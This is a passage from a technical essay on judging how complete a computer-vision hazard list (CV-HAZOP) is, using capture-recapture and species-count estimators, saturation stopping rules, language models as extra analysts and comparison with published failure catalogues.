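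With so few hazards, chance alone makes the estimates uncertain. The 95 per cent range is roughly 56 to 78 at the mid-point and 46 to 49 at the end. These ranges don't allow for errors in matching or scope. Widening the scope to include some customer enhancements that the project later abandoned raises the mid-point estimate from 67.5 to 83.6, because they add one hazard to the first list and seven to the second, with no new matches.

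The improvement between the audits is hard to interpret because a different auditor did the matching at the end. That auditor had not seen the first auditor's results, which kept the second judgement independent, but a more generous standard for matching could have produced part of the rise in overlap. New discoveries probably don't explain the whole rise. If Contractor 2 had simply added eight entries to its list, which grew by eight, and all of them matched, the overlap would have reached 30, not 35. The contractors may have replaced or reworded other entries, or the second auditor may have accepted pairs that the first would have rejected.

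A few different matching decisions could have removed the change in the estimate. With five more matches at the mid-point and five fewer at the end, both estimated totals would have been about 55 (45 × 33 / 27 and 40 × 41 / 30). The second auditor could have settled this by matching the mid-point lists again. In a new study, two people should separately match the same pair of lists, and the reviewer should report the estimate from each set of matches.

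### When some hazards are harder to find

Unequal difficulty is a more serious problem than matching, because more careful work does not remove it. Suppose a camera system has 100 visual hazards, and teams look for them separately. Sixty are easy, such as glare and heavy rain, and each team finds 90 per cent of them. The other 40 are hard, and each team finds only 10 per cent of them.

Each team finds 54 easy hazards and 4 hard ones, or 58 in total. The expected number of shared hazards is 60 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.1² = 49. The formula gives

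58 × 58 / 49 = 68.7

The teams have found 67 different hazards, so the estimate implies that they have missed about two. They have missed 33, nearly all of them hard to find. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists almost entirely of easy hazards. The overlap therefore measures how well the teams find easy hazards, but the formula applies that success rate to all hazards.

The same error affects a quicker test that a reviewer might try on CV-HAZOP. The raw lists are not public, but the reviewer can treat the merged list as one team's work. If a fresh team finds 50 hazards and 40 of them are on the list, the list contains an estimated 80 per cent of all hazards. This calculation doesn't use the number of entries on the list, so the reviewer need not work out how many are duplicates. But if three analysts with the abilities in the example had built the list, it would contain about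 71 of the 100 hazards, and a fourth analyst of the same kind would find 95 per cent of their own hazards already on it. A safety case that reported 95 per cent would overstate the list's coverage by 24 percentage points, even if everyone had followed the protocol.

With three teams, a reviewer can detect whether some hazards are harder to find than others. In the example, about 44 hazards would appear on all three teams' lists, 16 on exactly two and 11 on only one. If all hazards were equally easy to find, teams with the same individual and combined totals would produce about 38, 26 and 6. Having more hazards than this on all three lists or only one, and fewer on exactly two, suggests a mixture of easy and hard ones. With only two teams, the reviewer has to rely on the content of the entries. If the shared entries are glare, rain and darkness, while each team's own entries are unusual combinations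 or faults in the training data, the estimate is probably too low.

Statisticians have models that allow for unequal difficulty. One simple estimator, by the statistician Anne Chao, uses the numbers of hazards that exactly one team and exactly two teams found:

*N* ≈ hazards found by anyone + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *f*₁ is about 11 and *f*₂ about 16, so the estimate is about 75. This is closer to the true total of 100 than 69 is, but still far below it, and Chao intended the estimate as a lower bound. Suppose instead that there were 61 easy hazards that each team finds 90 per cent of the time, and 71 hard ones that each finds 5 per cent of the time. About 44 hazards would then be found by all three teams, 15 by two and 11 by one. These counts are almost the same as before, but the total would be 132. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from such similar counts whether the teams have missed 29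 hazards or 61, whatever model they use.

Sorting the hazards into groups and applying the formula to each group works in principle. In the original example, the easy group gives 54 × 54 / 48.6 = 60 and the hard group gives 4 × 4 / 0.4 = 40, both of which are correct. In practice, the two teams would have no hard hazard in common about two times out of three, and the formula would then require division by zero. A reviewer should still try separate estimates for each location. If the estimate for the algorithm rests on only one or two shared entries, the total for the whole list provides very little information about trained networks.

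Different methods are the more promising remedy, because a hazard that one method tends to miss may be easy for another. In an extreme case, the second team's method reverses the difficulties and finds 10 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second. Together the teams find 91 of the 100 hazards, compared with 67 before. But only nine hazards appear on both lists, so the formula now gives 58 × 42 / 9 = 271, a worse estimate of the total than before.

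A reviewer should therefore choose teams for what they are likely to add, and give less weight to the estimated total. The estimate will usually be too low when teams have similar training and methods, as the two defence contractors did, because some hazards are harder to find than others. It can be much too high when each team has focused on a different part of the problem or when their designs differ. The hazards that only one team found are better evidence than the estimate, because the reviewer can check whether each one is in the list under review.

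### Language models as extra analysts

Independent teams are expensive, but a language model can fill in a worksheet for almost nothing. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared a worksheet prepared by experts with the output of four models, each given the same process plant diagram and prompt. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, all well behind those available by late 2026. The cheapest cost 1.1 US cents per worksheet.

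All four scored above 86 per cent on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid in meaning. An entry can use the right terms in the right columns and still describe something that could not happen in the plant.

Invalid entries can greatly inflate a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose a model lists 100 hazards, of which only 30 are valid, and a human team lists 40, with 20 hazards on both lists. The model's raw count gives an estimate of 100 × 40 / 20 = 200 hazards, while counting only its valid entries gives 30 × 40 / 20 = 60. People therefore have to check the model's list before anyone counts it, without knowing which entries the human team also found.

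The time needed for checking also limits what cheap generation can achieve. At 1.1 cents each, a model could attempt all 383,214 double cells, which would take a human team centuries, for about $4,200. But if the model wrote one entry per double cell and an engineer spent one minute checking each, the checking would take almost 6,400 hours, or nearly four working years. Restricting the model to pairs that affect the same quantity, such as exposure time, would make better use of the engineer's time.

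Newer models have produced mixed results on car safety. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on cases from industrial projects. In every case, a car produced drive force when it should not have, while the weather, road layout, speed and other traffic varied. The models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk. With worked examples in the prompt, they scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but no model scored above 0.20 for the chain of events linking the scenario to the hazard. When generating hazards, the models failed mainly by omitting important details of the scenario.

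This weakness matters for camera hazards, which often consist of such details. A description of a braking failure can still be useful if it omits "low sun", but a description of glare needs that detail. However, the test does not show how well the models would find hazards unaided, because the prompt gave them the malfunction and the general hazard. To judge a particular model as a CV-HAZOP analyst, a reviewer could test it like a new human analyst, by giving it a sample of cells with their entries hidden and counting the valid hazards it returns.

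Automatic matching can also miss agreement between analyses that use different words. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that compares hazard analyses from several models. It uses STPA, a method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a control system. An early version compared identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models gave the same component different names. Counting shared words worked better, but gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing the meaning of sentences.

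Errors of that size could triple the estimate. For two lists of 40 hazards with 30 in common, the formula gives a total of 53. If a word matcher reduced the match rate by 50 percentage points, it would find only ten of the shared hazards, and the estimate would be 160. Comparing meanings carries the opposite risk of matching hazards that are different, particularly for HAZOP entries. "The medium is more transparent than expected" and "the medium is less transparent than expected" are opposite hazards, but they differ by one word and software is likely to rate them as similar. So software can propose matches, but a person has to confirm them.

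### Several runs are not several teams

Ten runs of one model can't stand in for ten independent analysts, because every run draws on the same training and will tend to have the same gaps, even though random variation makes the lists differ. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and a model can produce 70 of them but never the other 30. If each run lists a random 80 per cent of the 70, it lists 56, and two runs share 44.8 on average. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives 56 × 56 / 44.8 = 70, which is the number of hazards the model can produce, not the number in the system. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 70.

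Models from different companies are probably better, but they may still resemble each other more than people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts named different and complementary ones. The task was not hazard analysis, so the result is only suggestive.

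The same comparison supports using a model alongside people. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of those, but also three that the evaluator had missed. For hazard analysis, pairing one model with one human team may therefore be more useful than pairing two models.

Training data can also make a model less independent of the list under review. CV-HAZOP has been public since 2015, so a model may have been trained on it or on papers that discuss it. A high overlap might then mean that the model has reproduced the list. Examples in the prompt can also reduce independence. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used worked examples and other techniques to improve a model's analysis of a deployable water production system. Using such examples is reasonable when the aim is a better draft, but a reviewer who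 wants an independent list should take them from a different kind of system.

### Why people should write their own list first

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an engineer who starts from a model's draft will find fewer hazards than one who starts without a draft. The draft influences which hazards the engineer considers relevant. Checking its entries leaves less time to look for others, and the engineer may doubt a hazard that is missing from it. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes to produce.

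Siddique turns this argument into formulas for four ways of working. In the calculations, Siddique assumes that a person working alone finds 85 per cent of the safety issues and a model finds 65 per cent.

| Way of working | Who does what | Modelled share found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The model writes a draft and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the model work separately, then a lead analyst merges the lists | 88% |
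| Tool augmentation | People do the analysis and the model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person finishes a list, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

None of the four percentages is a measurement. To obtain the 68 per cent, Siddique assumes that the draft narrows the reviewer's view to 80 per cent of the possible issues, that 30 per cent of the effort remains for independent searching, that the reviewer keeps 70 per cent of findings absent from the draft, and that the available time falls to 60 per cent. Multiplying these leaves the reviewer with about a tenth of his or her normal ability to find what the model missed:

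0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 = 0.68

If the draft had no such effects, the same formula would give 95 per cent, so the whole loss comes from the assumptions. Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering and calls for controlled studies to measure them.

The ranking of the two best arrangements is also unreliable. Nearly all of the 12 per cent that independent analysis misses comes from an assumed blind spot that the people and the model share. The formula for human-initiated exploration has no term for this blind spot, which is enough to explain its two-point lead. Siddique also says that a draft from the model does no harm if the model finds at least 74 per cent of the issues, but the formula gives 84 per cent with the stated values.

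The paper's measurements come from other researchers, and few are directly relevant to the order of work. In one field experiment with 758 consultants, who were not analysing hazards, AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In studies of hazard analysis, 64 per cent of one set of model responses contained useful information, and experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated. These results describe the quality of a model's output, not its effect on an engineer who reads it first.

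An analyst who has seen the model's list can no longer provide an independent count, so the case for separate lists holds regardless of Siddique's percentages. The safest order is for the human teams to finish and date their lists while the model produces its own, and for the reviewer then to match the lists and calculate any estimate. After that, the reviewer can give the merged list to the model and ask for gaps. Any valid hazard found at this stage belongs on the list but not in the estimate.

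## Deciding when new entries have dried up

Whether people or language models propose the hazards, a common argument for stopping the search is that new entries have become rare. The team plots the number of distinct entries against its effort, measured in hours, sessions or suggestions. The curve climbs steeply at first, when almost every suggestion is new, and flattens as more suggestions repeat earlier ones. The team stops when further work yields few or no new entries, a point known as saturation.

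Unlike capture-recapture, this argument needs only one team. But the curve shows what a particular team found with a particular method, so it can flatten while many hazards are still missing.

### Keeping the record and fixing the rule

To draw the curve, the team has to log every suggestion as it comes, including repeats, with the analyst's name, the time, the cell that prompted it and the original wording. Repeats matter because twenty suggestions that all repeat earlier ones are evidence of saturation, while an afternoon without any suggestions may only mean that the analysts had stopped thinking. Analysts tend not to mention a hazard that is already on the list, and if someone does, an editor will probably delete it.

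Researchers who conduct interviews face the same decision. Guest, Bunce and Johnson, in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, describe saturation as the point at which the data yield no new information or themes. According to FHI 360's *Riddle me this*, two to three focus groups will probably capture about 80 per cent of the themes on a topic, and three to six are probably enough for 90 per cent of the important ones. These figures assume fairly similar participants and a semi-structured list of questions, and they apply to each sub-population separately. For a hazard list, optical engineers and machine-learning engineers are different sub-populations. Each location also needs its own curve, because a combined curve could hide the fact that new entries are still appearing for the algorithm after they have stopped for light sources.

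Some interview researchers use a stopping rule with three numbers: a base, a run and a threshold. A hazard team might take its first six sessions as the base and the next three as the run, and stop if the run increases the number of distinct entries by less than 5 per cent. If the first six sessions produced 120 distinct entries and the next three added five, the increase is 4.2 per cent and the team stops.

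The team should choose these numbers before it starts, because several sessions in a row can often produce nothing new by chance. Suppose every session has a constant 30 per cent chance of producing something new. Three sessions chosen in advance will all be empty about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34 per cent). A team that continues until it sees three empty sessions in a row has an 86 per cent chance of seeing them within ten sessions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of something new is below 30 per cent, the team would need to plan nine sessions and find all of them empty. To show that it is below 10 per cent, the team would need 29 planned sessions, all empty.

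### Estimating what is left from the repeats

A team can also use the log to make two estimates that draw on more of the data than just the end of the curve. Suppose the team has suggested 300 distinct entries, 220 of them once, 60 twice and 20 three times, for a total of 400 suggestions.

The first estimate is the chance that the next suggestion will be new. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of entries suggested exactly once, divided by the number of suggestions:

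Chance that the next suggestion is new ≈ 220 / 400 = 0.55

This works because a suggestion picked at random from the 400 can be treated as the next one, with the other 399 already seen. It would be new only if nobody else had made it, which is true of 220 of the 400.

The second estimate is the number of entries that nobody has suggested yet. Anne Chao's formula, which applied above to hazards found by one or two teams, also works with entries suggested once or twice:

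Unseen entries ≈ 220² / (2 × 60) = 403

If many entries came up once and few came up twice, most entries are hard to think of, so many more have probably not come up at all. The estimated total is 703, of which the team has found 43 per cent. That total is a lower bound if some entries are easier to think of than others.

A related formula predicts that another 400 suggestions would add about 170 entries, bringing the list to 470. Ecologists advise against extrapolating much beyond double the sample size.

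Both estimates concern only what people suggest, so a hazard that analysts hardly ever think of adds almost nothing to the 0.55, even if cars encounter it every day. The estimate of 403 unseen entries also doesn't measure risk, since it leaves out how often each hazard occurs and how much harm it could do.

### One hazard or two?

The estimates depend heavily on which suggestions count as the same entry. Suppose a reviewer decides that 80 of the 220 entries suggested only once are 40 pairs that differ only in wording, such as "mist" and "thin fog". Merging each pair leaves 140 entries suggested once and adds 40 suggested twice. A reviewer who is stricter about duplicates might find 80 such pairs.

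| Pairs merged | Distinct entries | Suggested once | Suggested twice | Chance that the next is new | Estimated unseen | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 220 | 60 | 0.55 | 403 | 43% |
| 40 | 260 | 140 | 100 | 0.35 | 98 | 73% |
| 80 | 220 | 60 | 140 | 0.15 | 13 | 94% |

The same 400 suggestions can therefore support the claim that the list is less than half complete or that it is nearly finished. Merging also changes how much an unseen entry covers. If the reviewer merges all kinds of fog, smoke and spray into "reduced visibility", each of the 13 unseen entries may be an equally broad group of conditions.

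Many entries in CV-HAZOP could be merged. The 2017 journal version, which Zendel reprints in his dissertation, has eight separate entries for situations that overexpose an image, including a lamp that is too strong, a reflecting object too close to the camera, a scene with too few shadows and an exposure that is too long. Someone interested only in the effect on the image would count all eight as one hazard, but a test engineer would have to stage each of these four differently. The finer count is better here because the list is meant to suggest tests. As with matching two teams' lists, the rule for merging entries has to be set before making the estimate, and a reviewer should also ask for the results under at least one coarser rule.

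Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, question whether saturation is a useful concept for thematic analysis, a method of identifying themes in interviews and similar material. They argue that researchers create themes through interpretation rather than finding them in a fixed set. This objection is weaker for visual hazards, because fog dims an image whether or not anyone lists it. It still applies in part, because analysts decide where one entry ends and another begins, as the table shows.

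### Why one pass through a grid is not a sample

Both estimates assume that each suggestion is an independent draw from the same pool and that a hazard can come up repeatedly. An ecologist netting insects in a forest roughly meets these conditions, but a team working through a grid visits each cell only once, so an entry has little chance to come up again. If each of CV-HAZOP's 947 entries counted as one suggestion, Good-Turing would give a chance of 947 / 947 = 1 that the next is new, and Chao's formula would divide by zero. Both results would follow from the way the team worked, regardless of how many hazards are missing.

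The curve would be no more informative if the team took the cells in random order. It would climb in almost a straight line and end abruptly at the last cell, because the grid had run out.

Applying the guidewords in a different order could flatten the curve of new entries without the list being any closer to complete. Guidewords about time fit some locations poorly, so a team that left them until last would see new entries become rarer, while a team that began with them would see new entries become more common, even though both would end up with the same list.

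To obtain a usable sample, a reviewer can draw 60 cells at random and give them to ten analysts, who each work through them alone and in a different order. The reviewer logs how many of the ten proposed each hazard. Each analyst counts as one sweep of the insect net, and the reviewer enters the numbers of hazards proposed by exactly one and exactly two analysts into Chao's formula. The result applies only to hazards that these 60 cells can prompt. To find hazards beyond the grid, the reviewer could instead show the analysts randomly chosen photographs from the system's operating area.

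### Did CV-HAZOP keep growing?

Zendel and colleagues first published 947 entries, and Zendel reported 1,470 in 2023. If the difference were all growth, the list would have gained 523 entries, or 55 per cent, and would have been far from saturated when it first came out.

The row numbers suggest otherwise. The 2017 journal version still gives a total of 947 meaningful entries, but it also numbers each row, and the row for incomplete models is number 1350. If the numbers are consecutive, the worksheet already had at least 1,350 rows in 2017, about 400 more than the total given. Row 1350 is unlikely to be a late addition at the end of the list, because the numbers follow the order of the locations. They start with light sources and reach the algorithm, the last location, around there.

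So 1,470 is probably a count of all rows, whether or not the team judged them meaningful. If nobody has renumbered the list, at most 120 rows can be new since 2017, and some of those probably existed by then. Meaningless cells are unlikely to account for the whole difference of 523. They would have to make up 59 per cent of the grid, and the team's chart shows that most combinations had a meaning. Cross-references and rows marked "MISSING" could account for the rest of the difference.

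The list may still have grown. The dissertation's abstract mentions "over 1000 entries". If that counts only meaningful entries, at least 54 were added, but it could also be a loose description of the 1,470. Comparing dated copies of the worksheet, identifier by identifier, would show whether the list grew. Until then, a safety case should not cite the two totals as evidence that the list has grown by half, or that the team has been updating it as planned.

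The total of 947 in both 2015 and 2017 isn't evidence of saturation either, because the journal version added experiments and explanation but reported no further round of analysis that could have raised the count. The team published no discovery curve in either year. It could still draw one for its original year of work if the contributors kept dated worksheets from before they merged their findings.

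### Other reasons for a flat curve

Even with a full log and repeated sampling, new entries may become rare for reasons other than a shortage of hazards.

| Reason | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tired analysts | Suggestions of every kind become rarer late in the day or the project | Give a rested analyst some of the last cells |
| The same people | Each analyst runs out of personal experience | Bring in someone from another field and see whether the curve rises |
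| The same prompts | Analysts learn to give the same answer to each guide word | Hold a session with photographs or repair records |
| A closed model | No cell asks about a missing parameter | Collect suggestions without the grid and count those that fit no cell |
| Looser matching | The person sorting the suggestions files late ones under broad existing entries | Have someone sort all suggestions again in random order |

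A reviewer can measure the effect of tiredness with control cells, whose known entries are hidden from the analysts. Suppose a team finds 12 new entries in the morning and six in the afternoon, and its success rate on the control entries falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Dividing the new entries by these rates gives 15 for each session (12 / 0.8 and 6 / 0.4), so tiredness accounts for the whole drop and it isn't a sign of saturation.

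The closed model is harder to deal with, because rested analysts and new colleagues will still answer the questions that the grid contains.

### Lessons from software testing

The species-counting argument has been tried most thoroughly in software testing. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Each input corresponds to a caught insect, and each path through the code to a species. In one example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library.

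| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

Both estimates put the search closer to its end after 24 hours than after 12, but the time since the last discovery suggests the opposite. Böhme found that this waiting time could change by up to four orders of magnitude within a minute. A hazard team that stops because "nothing new came up this week" relies on the same unstable signal.

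The estimates were also sometimes wrong. At 12 hours, Chao's formula gave a total of about 6,370 paths, but the estimate after the full week was 5,408. The earlier figure was supposed to be a lower bound, yet it was probably almost a thousand too high, perhaps because AFL changes the inputs it generates as it finds ones that reach new code. This adaptation can also produce sudden gains. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 per cent, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. Human analysts adapt in a similar way, since an engineer who remembers one odd failure may soon think of several more.

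Böhme limits all these claims to inputs that AFL could generate by altering its starting files with its own methods. The 98 per cent is therefore a share of the paths AFL would eventually find, not of all the paths in the program. Likewise, a saturated CV-HAZOP session would have found most of what those analysts could get from those guide words.

New finds may also arrive in clusters. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an input that enters a long, rarely visited branch of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. This raises the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21 new pieces per input, which can't be a probability. They propose counting the inputs that contain at least one singleton instead of counting the singletons. In the example, this estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. In tests on real programs, the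 new estimate's median error was one-fifth that of Good-Turing.

Hazard suggestions are likely to cluster too. Suppose a specialist in trained networks attends one of a team's 20 sessions and contributes 15 hazards that nobody else mentions. If these are the only singletons, the Good-Turing estimate is 15 / 20 = 0.75 new entries per session, while the alternative gives a 1 / 20 = 5 per cent chance that the next session will produce anything new. Both can be correct, but the 5 per cent alone would be a poor reason to stop. An estimate that is too high mainly wastes a tester's computer time, but a hazard team that stops too early could miss another 15 hazards that a different specialist would have known.

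### Applying the argument to recorded driving

Developers of automated vehicles could make a similar argument by sorting recorded traffic into scenario types and waiting for new types to become rare. Recordings have an advantage over analysts' suggestions because they sample what vehicles encounter. The Good-Turing estimate then approximates the share of driving that involves an unrecorded type.

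Even if unrecorded types make up a very small share of driving, a fleet can meet them often. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 one-minute recordings and find 12 types that occur only once. The chance that the next minute shows a new type is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12 per cent, and the curve of new types looks almost flat. One car driven for an hour a day would still meet an unrecorded type about every two weeks, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet one about 72 times a day.

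The calculation treats each minute as a separate draw, but fog that lasts an hour fills 60 recordings in a row. A rare condition can then look common because it appears in many recordings instead of one, and the estimate comes out too low. Treating each journey as one sample, as Lee and Böhme do with each run of a program, reduces this error. The estimate would still apply only to the roads and seasons in the recordings, so if the engineers recorded only in summer, more summer journeys would not add snow to the list.

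## Comparing the list with published research and other catalogues

Recordings take years to collect, but researchers have already published a great deal about what makes vision software fail. A reviewer can use the causes they report as a reference set and count how many appear in CV-HAZOP. The list's coverage is the share of in-scope hazards from other sources that it contains.

CV-HAZOP's creators do not report comparing their list with published research or other catalogues. In the journal version that Zendel reprints, their review of earlier work gives three examples of visual hazards from stereo vision research: sudden jumps in depth, flat surfaces and fine geometric structures. They don't say there which entries cover these hazards or what share of the hazards in the literature the list contains. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other work that identified risks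 for a vision system as a whole, so they saw no comparable catalogue to check against. Their published comparisons instead check test images against the list.

The 89 per cent coverage that Caseley and colleagues quote from Suokas for HAZOP can't fill this gap. Suokas calculated it against the hazards that analysts identified in Suokas's experiment and that HAZOP was supposed to look for, so it involved no published research or cameras. Caseley and colleagues could not calculate coverage for their two defence contractors, because the measure applies to a single technique and both teams had used several. They also found no published evidence that industry had used Suokas's measures.

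### Drawing the sample

The reviewer should define the literature precisely enough for someone else to collect the same papers. For example, it might be every paper on camera-based pedestrian detection at three named conferences between 2019 and 2025. Someone then copies out each reported cause of failure in its original wording. This person should not have read CV-HAZOP, because a person who knows the list will tend to notice the causes that are on it.

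Papers describe failures at different stages, so the extractor also needs to know which stage to record. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that fails to stop at a stop sign. The triggering condition is an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a neural network. The network is brittle, so the patch makes it miss the sign. The patch is the item to record and compare with CV-HAZOP, because "missed sign" would match every entry whose consequence is a missed detection.

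Counting every mention of a cause of failure can inflate the list's coverage, because papers mention popular topics repeatedly. Suppose the papers contain 200 mentions of 60 different causes, and the list includes 45 of those causes. Coverage is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 63 to 84. If those 45 include glare, rain and darkness, they might account for 180 of the 200 mentions, and a reviewer who counted mentions would report 90 per cent.

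### A rule for what counts as a match

The CV-HAZOP team concedes that analysts may read the same generic entry in considerably different ways. Its own rewording of the list for stereo vision, in the supplement to *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), shows how different the readings can be. Generic entry 63 is a light source that moves faster than expected, and its hazard is too little light. The stereo version is a long, thin lamp, such as a neon tube, that overexposes part of the image. Generic entry 383 is an object with a completely different shape from the one expected, and the stereo version is a house front with a regular grid of windows.

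A mapper who reads only the generic meaning of entry 383 could match it to almost any unusual object. Under a stricter rule, a cause matches an entry only if a test engineer who has read the entry, but has never heard of the cause, would stage a test that includes that cause. The mapper should read the entry's meaning, consequence and example together, and record the row number of each match.

The rule must also cover cross-references. Row 20 of *Our Annotaed Verison of CV HAZOP Checklist* describes a light source far from the scene, but only refers to other rows instead of giving a consequence. Such a row should count only if the rows it refers to would also match.

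A second person should map some of the causes without seeing the first person's answers. Suppose both map the same 30 causes, and the first finds a match for 24 and the second for 21. They agree on whether a match exists for 25 of the 30, or 83 per cent. Two people who matched causes at random at those rates would agree 62 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so 83 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The reviewer should also check whether they chose the same rows. If both find a match for "wet road" but in unrelated rows, at least one of them has probably read an entry too broadly.

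The reviewer then reports every miss as absent from the list, present only in vague form, or outside the model's scope. The mapper has to search the whole worksheet before recording a cause as absent, because a hazard can be in an unexpected cell, as the dim light source was.

### Twelve causes from two catalogues

A catalogue saves the reviewer some of this work, because its compilers have already extracted the causes. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch list fourteen weaknesses, which they call safety concerns, in neural networks that perceive the road. They reworked the list from an earlier one of nine after discussions with other experts. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021) lists factors that affect lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Many of these factors also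 affect cameras.

The table applies the strict rule to twelve causes and conditions that the two papers mention.

| Cause | Source | Closest CV-HAZOP entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars or trees hide an object | Adee and colleagues | Only part of the object is visible | Present |
| The edge of the view cuts off an object | Adee and colleagues | Only part of the object is visible | Present |
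| Bus windows reflect other objects | Adee and colleagues | An object acts as a mirror, and the software takes the reflections for real | Present |
| Strong light | Adee and colleagues | A light source is too strong | Present |
| Exhaust gas | Adee and colleagues | The medium is optically thicker than expected | Vague |
| The sensor ages | Abrecht and colleagues | A well-lit image contains strong static noise | Vague |
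| An unfamiliar road sign | Abrecht and colleagues | The algorithm's model misses essential situations | Vague |
| Electric scooters, a new kind of road user | Abrecht and colleagues | The algorithm's model misses essential situations | Vague |
| An adversarial patch | Abrecht and colleagues | Two very different textures touch on one object | Absent |
| Steel bridges and tin cans mislead radar | Adee and colleagues | None | Outside scope |
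| Operating conditions are too complex to specify fully | Abrecht and colleagues | None | Outside scope |
| The data leave out rare cases | Abrecht and colleagues | None | Outside scope |

The adversarial patch shows why the mapper has to read the whole entry. A patch on a stop sign puts two very different textures on one object, but the hazard in that entry is the strong contrast where the textures meet. An engineer could test for it with any two ordinary patterns, and nothing in the entry would lead the engineer to design a pattern that deceives a network.

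Nine of the twelve causes are within scope. The list contains four of them, so coverage under the strict rule is 4 / 9, or 44 per cent. Counting the four vague matches as well raises it to 8 / 9, or 89 per cent, which happens to equal Suokas's figure. If the reviewer kept the three out-of-scope causes in the denominator, the two results would fall to 33 and 67 per cent. With only nine causes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the strict figure runs from 14 to 79 per cent, so this example is too small to measure the list's coverage and serves only to illustrate the method.

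The difference between the two sources is more informative than the total. The list contains four of the five in-scope causes from Adee and colleagues, which mostly concern light and visibility. It contains none of the four from Abrecht and colleagues in a form specific enough to test, and three of those four concern what a network has learned. If these rates held in a larger sample, coverage would be 64 per cent with 80 causes of the first kind and 20 of the second, but 16 per cent with those numbers reversed. A reviewer should therefore report coverage separately for optics and for trained networks.

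The safety case should name the analysis that deals with causes outside the list's scope. For example, CV-HAZOP has no location for collecting training data, so gaps in the data don't count as omissions from its list, but they can still cause a crash.

The two catalogues are less independent than two random papers would be, because Bosch engineers worked on both and both draw on ISO 21448. Adee and colleagues start from an earlier edition's list of scenario factors, which they describe as non-exhaustive. Abrecht and colleagues designed their concerns to fit the standard's model of cause and effect. A third catalogue from the same circle would probably add more items than new ideas.

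Abrecht and colleagues also argue that nobody can determine every relevant property of an open road, because the possible combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels. If they are right, no catalogue, including theirs, can be a complete reference set. They add that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one. A reviewer should therefore consider how dangerous each missing hazard is, since a list with 95 per cent coverage may still lack the most dangerous one.

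### Shared knowledge

High coverage of the literature is weak evidence that the list is complete, because CV-HAZOP's contributors included vision experts who already knew much of that literature. *UnrealStereo* (2016), which presents a tool for testing stereo vision in simulated scenes, describes hazards such as shiny surfaces as well known to the community. An expert could list many of them from memory without using the guide words.

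A reviewer can measure this effect by asking a vision expert to write such a list in an afternoon, then mapping the same causes to it. If the expert's list covers 80 per cent of them and CV-HAZOP covers 85 per cent, the guide words and the year of work have added only five percentage points on this measure. The gain may be larger for unpublished hazards, but this comparison can't detect it.

Another test uses causes that researchers first reported after the list was finished. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, put the list at about 1,500 potential weaknesses, which is close to Zendel's total for 2023. Few entries seem to have been added in between, although Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger had invited the whole community to contribute. Causes first published from 2019 onwards are therefore a reasonably fair test. Suppose the list contains 76 of 80 older causes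 (95 per cent) but only 28 of 40 newer ones (70 per cent). Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, and the 70 per cent would be the better guide to the list's coverage of hazards that are still unknown.

Some papers have to be left out of both groups. *UnrealStereo*, for example, took its approach to hazards from the CV-HAZOP team's framework, so finding its hazards on the list would be partly circular evidence that the list is complete.

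### Hazards that are easy to photograph or simulate

Researchers publish on hazards for which they can get data. Adee and colleagues say they chose their factors partly by whether they could record and label them. Published test images have similar gaps. Zendel and co-authors searched five groups of stereo datasets for the 117 hazards on their specialised list and found only 48. No dataset had an image from a camera with a cracked lens, or from a stereo pair with dried mud on one lens or one sensor out of focus. All three could easily happen to a car, but few researchers would break a lens to collect test images.

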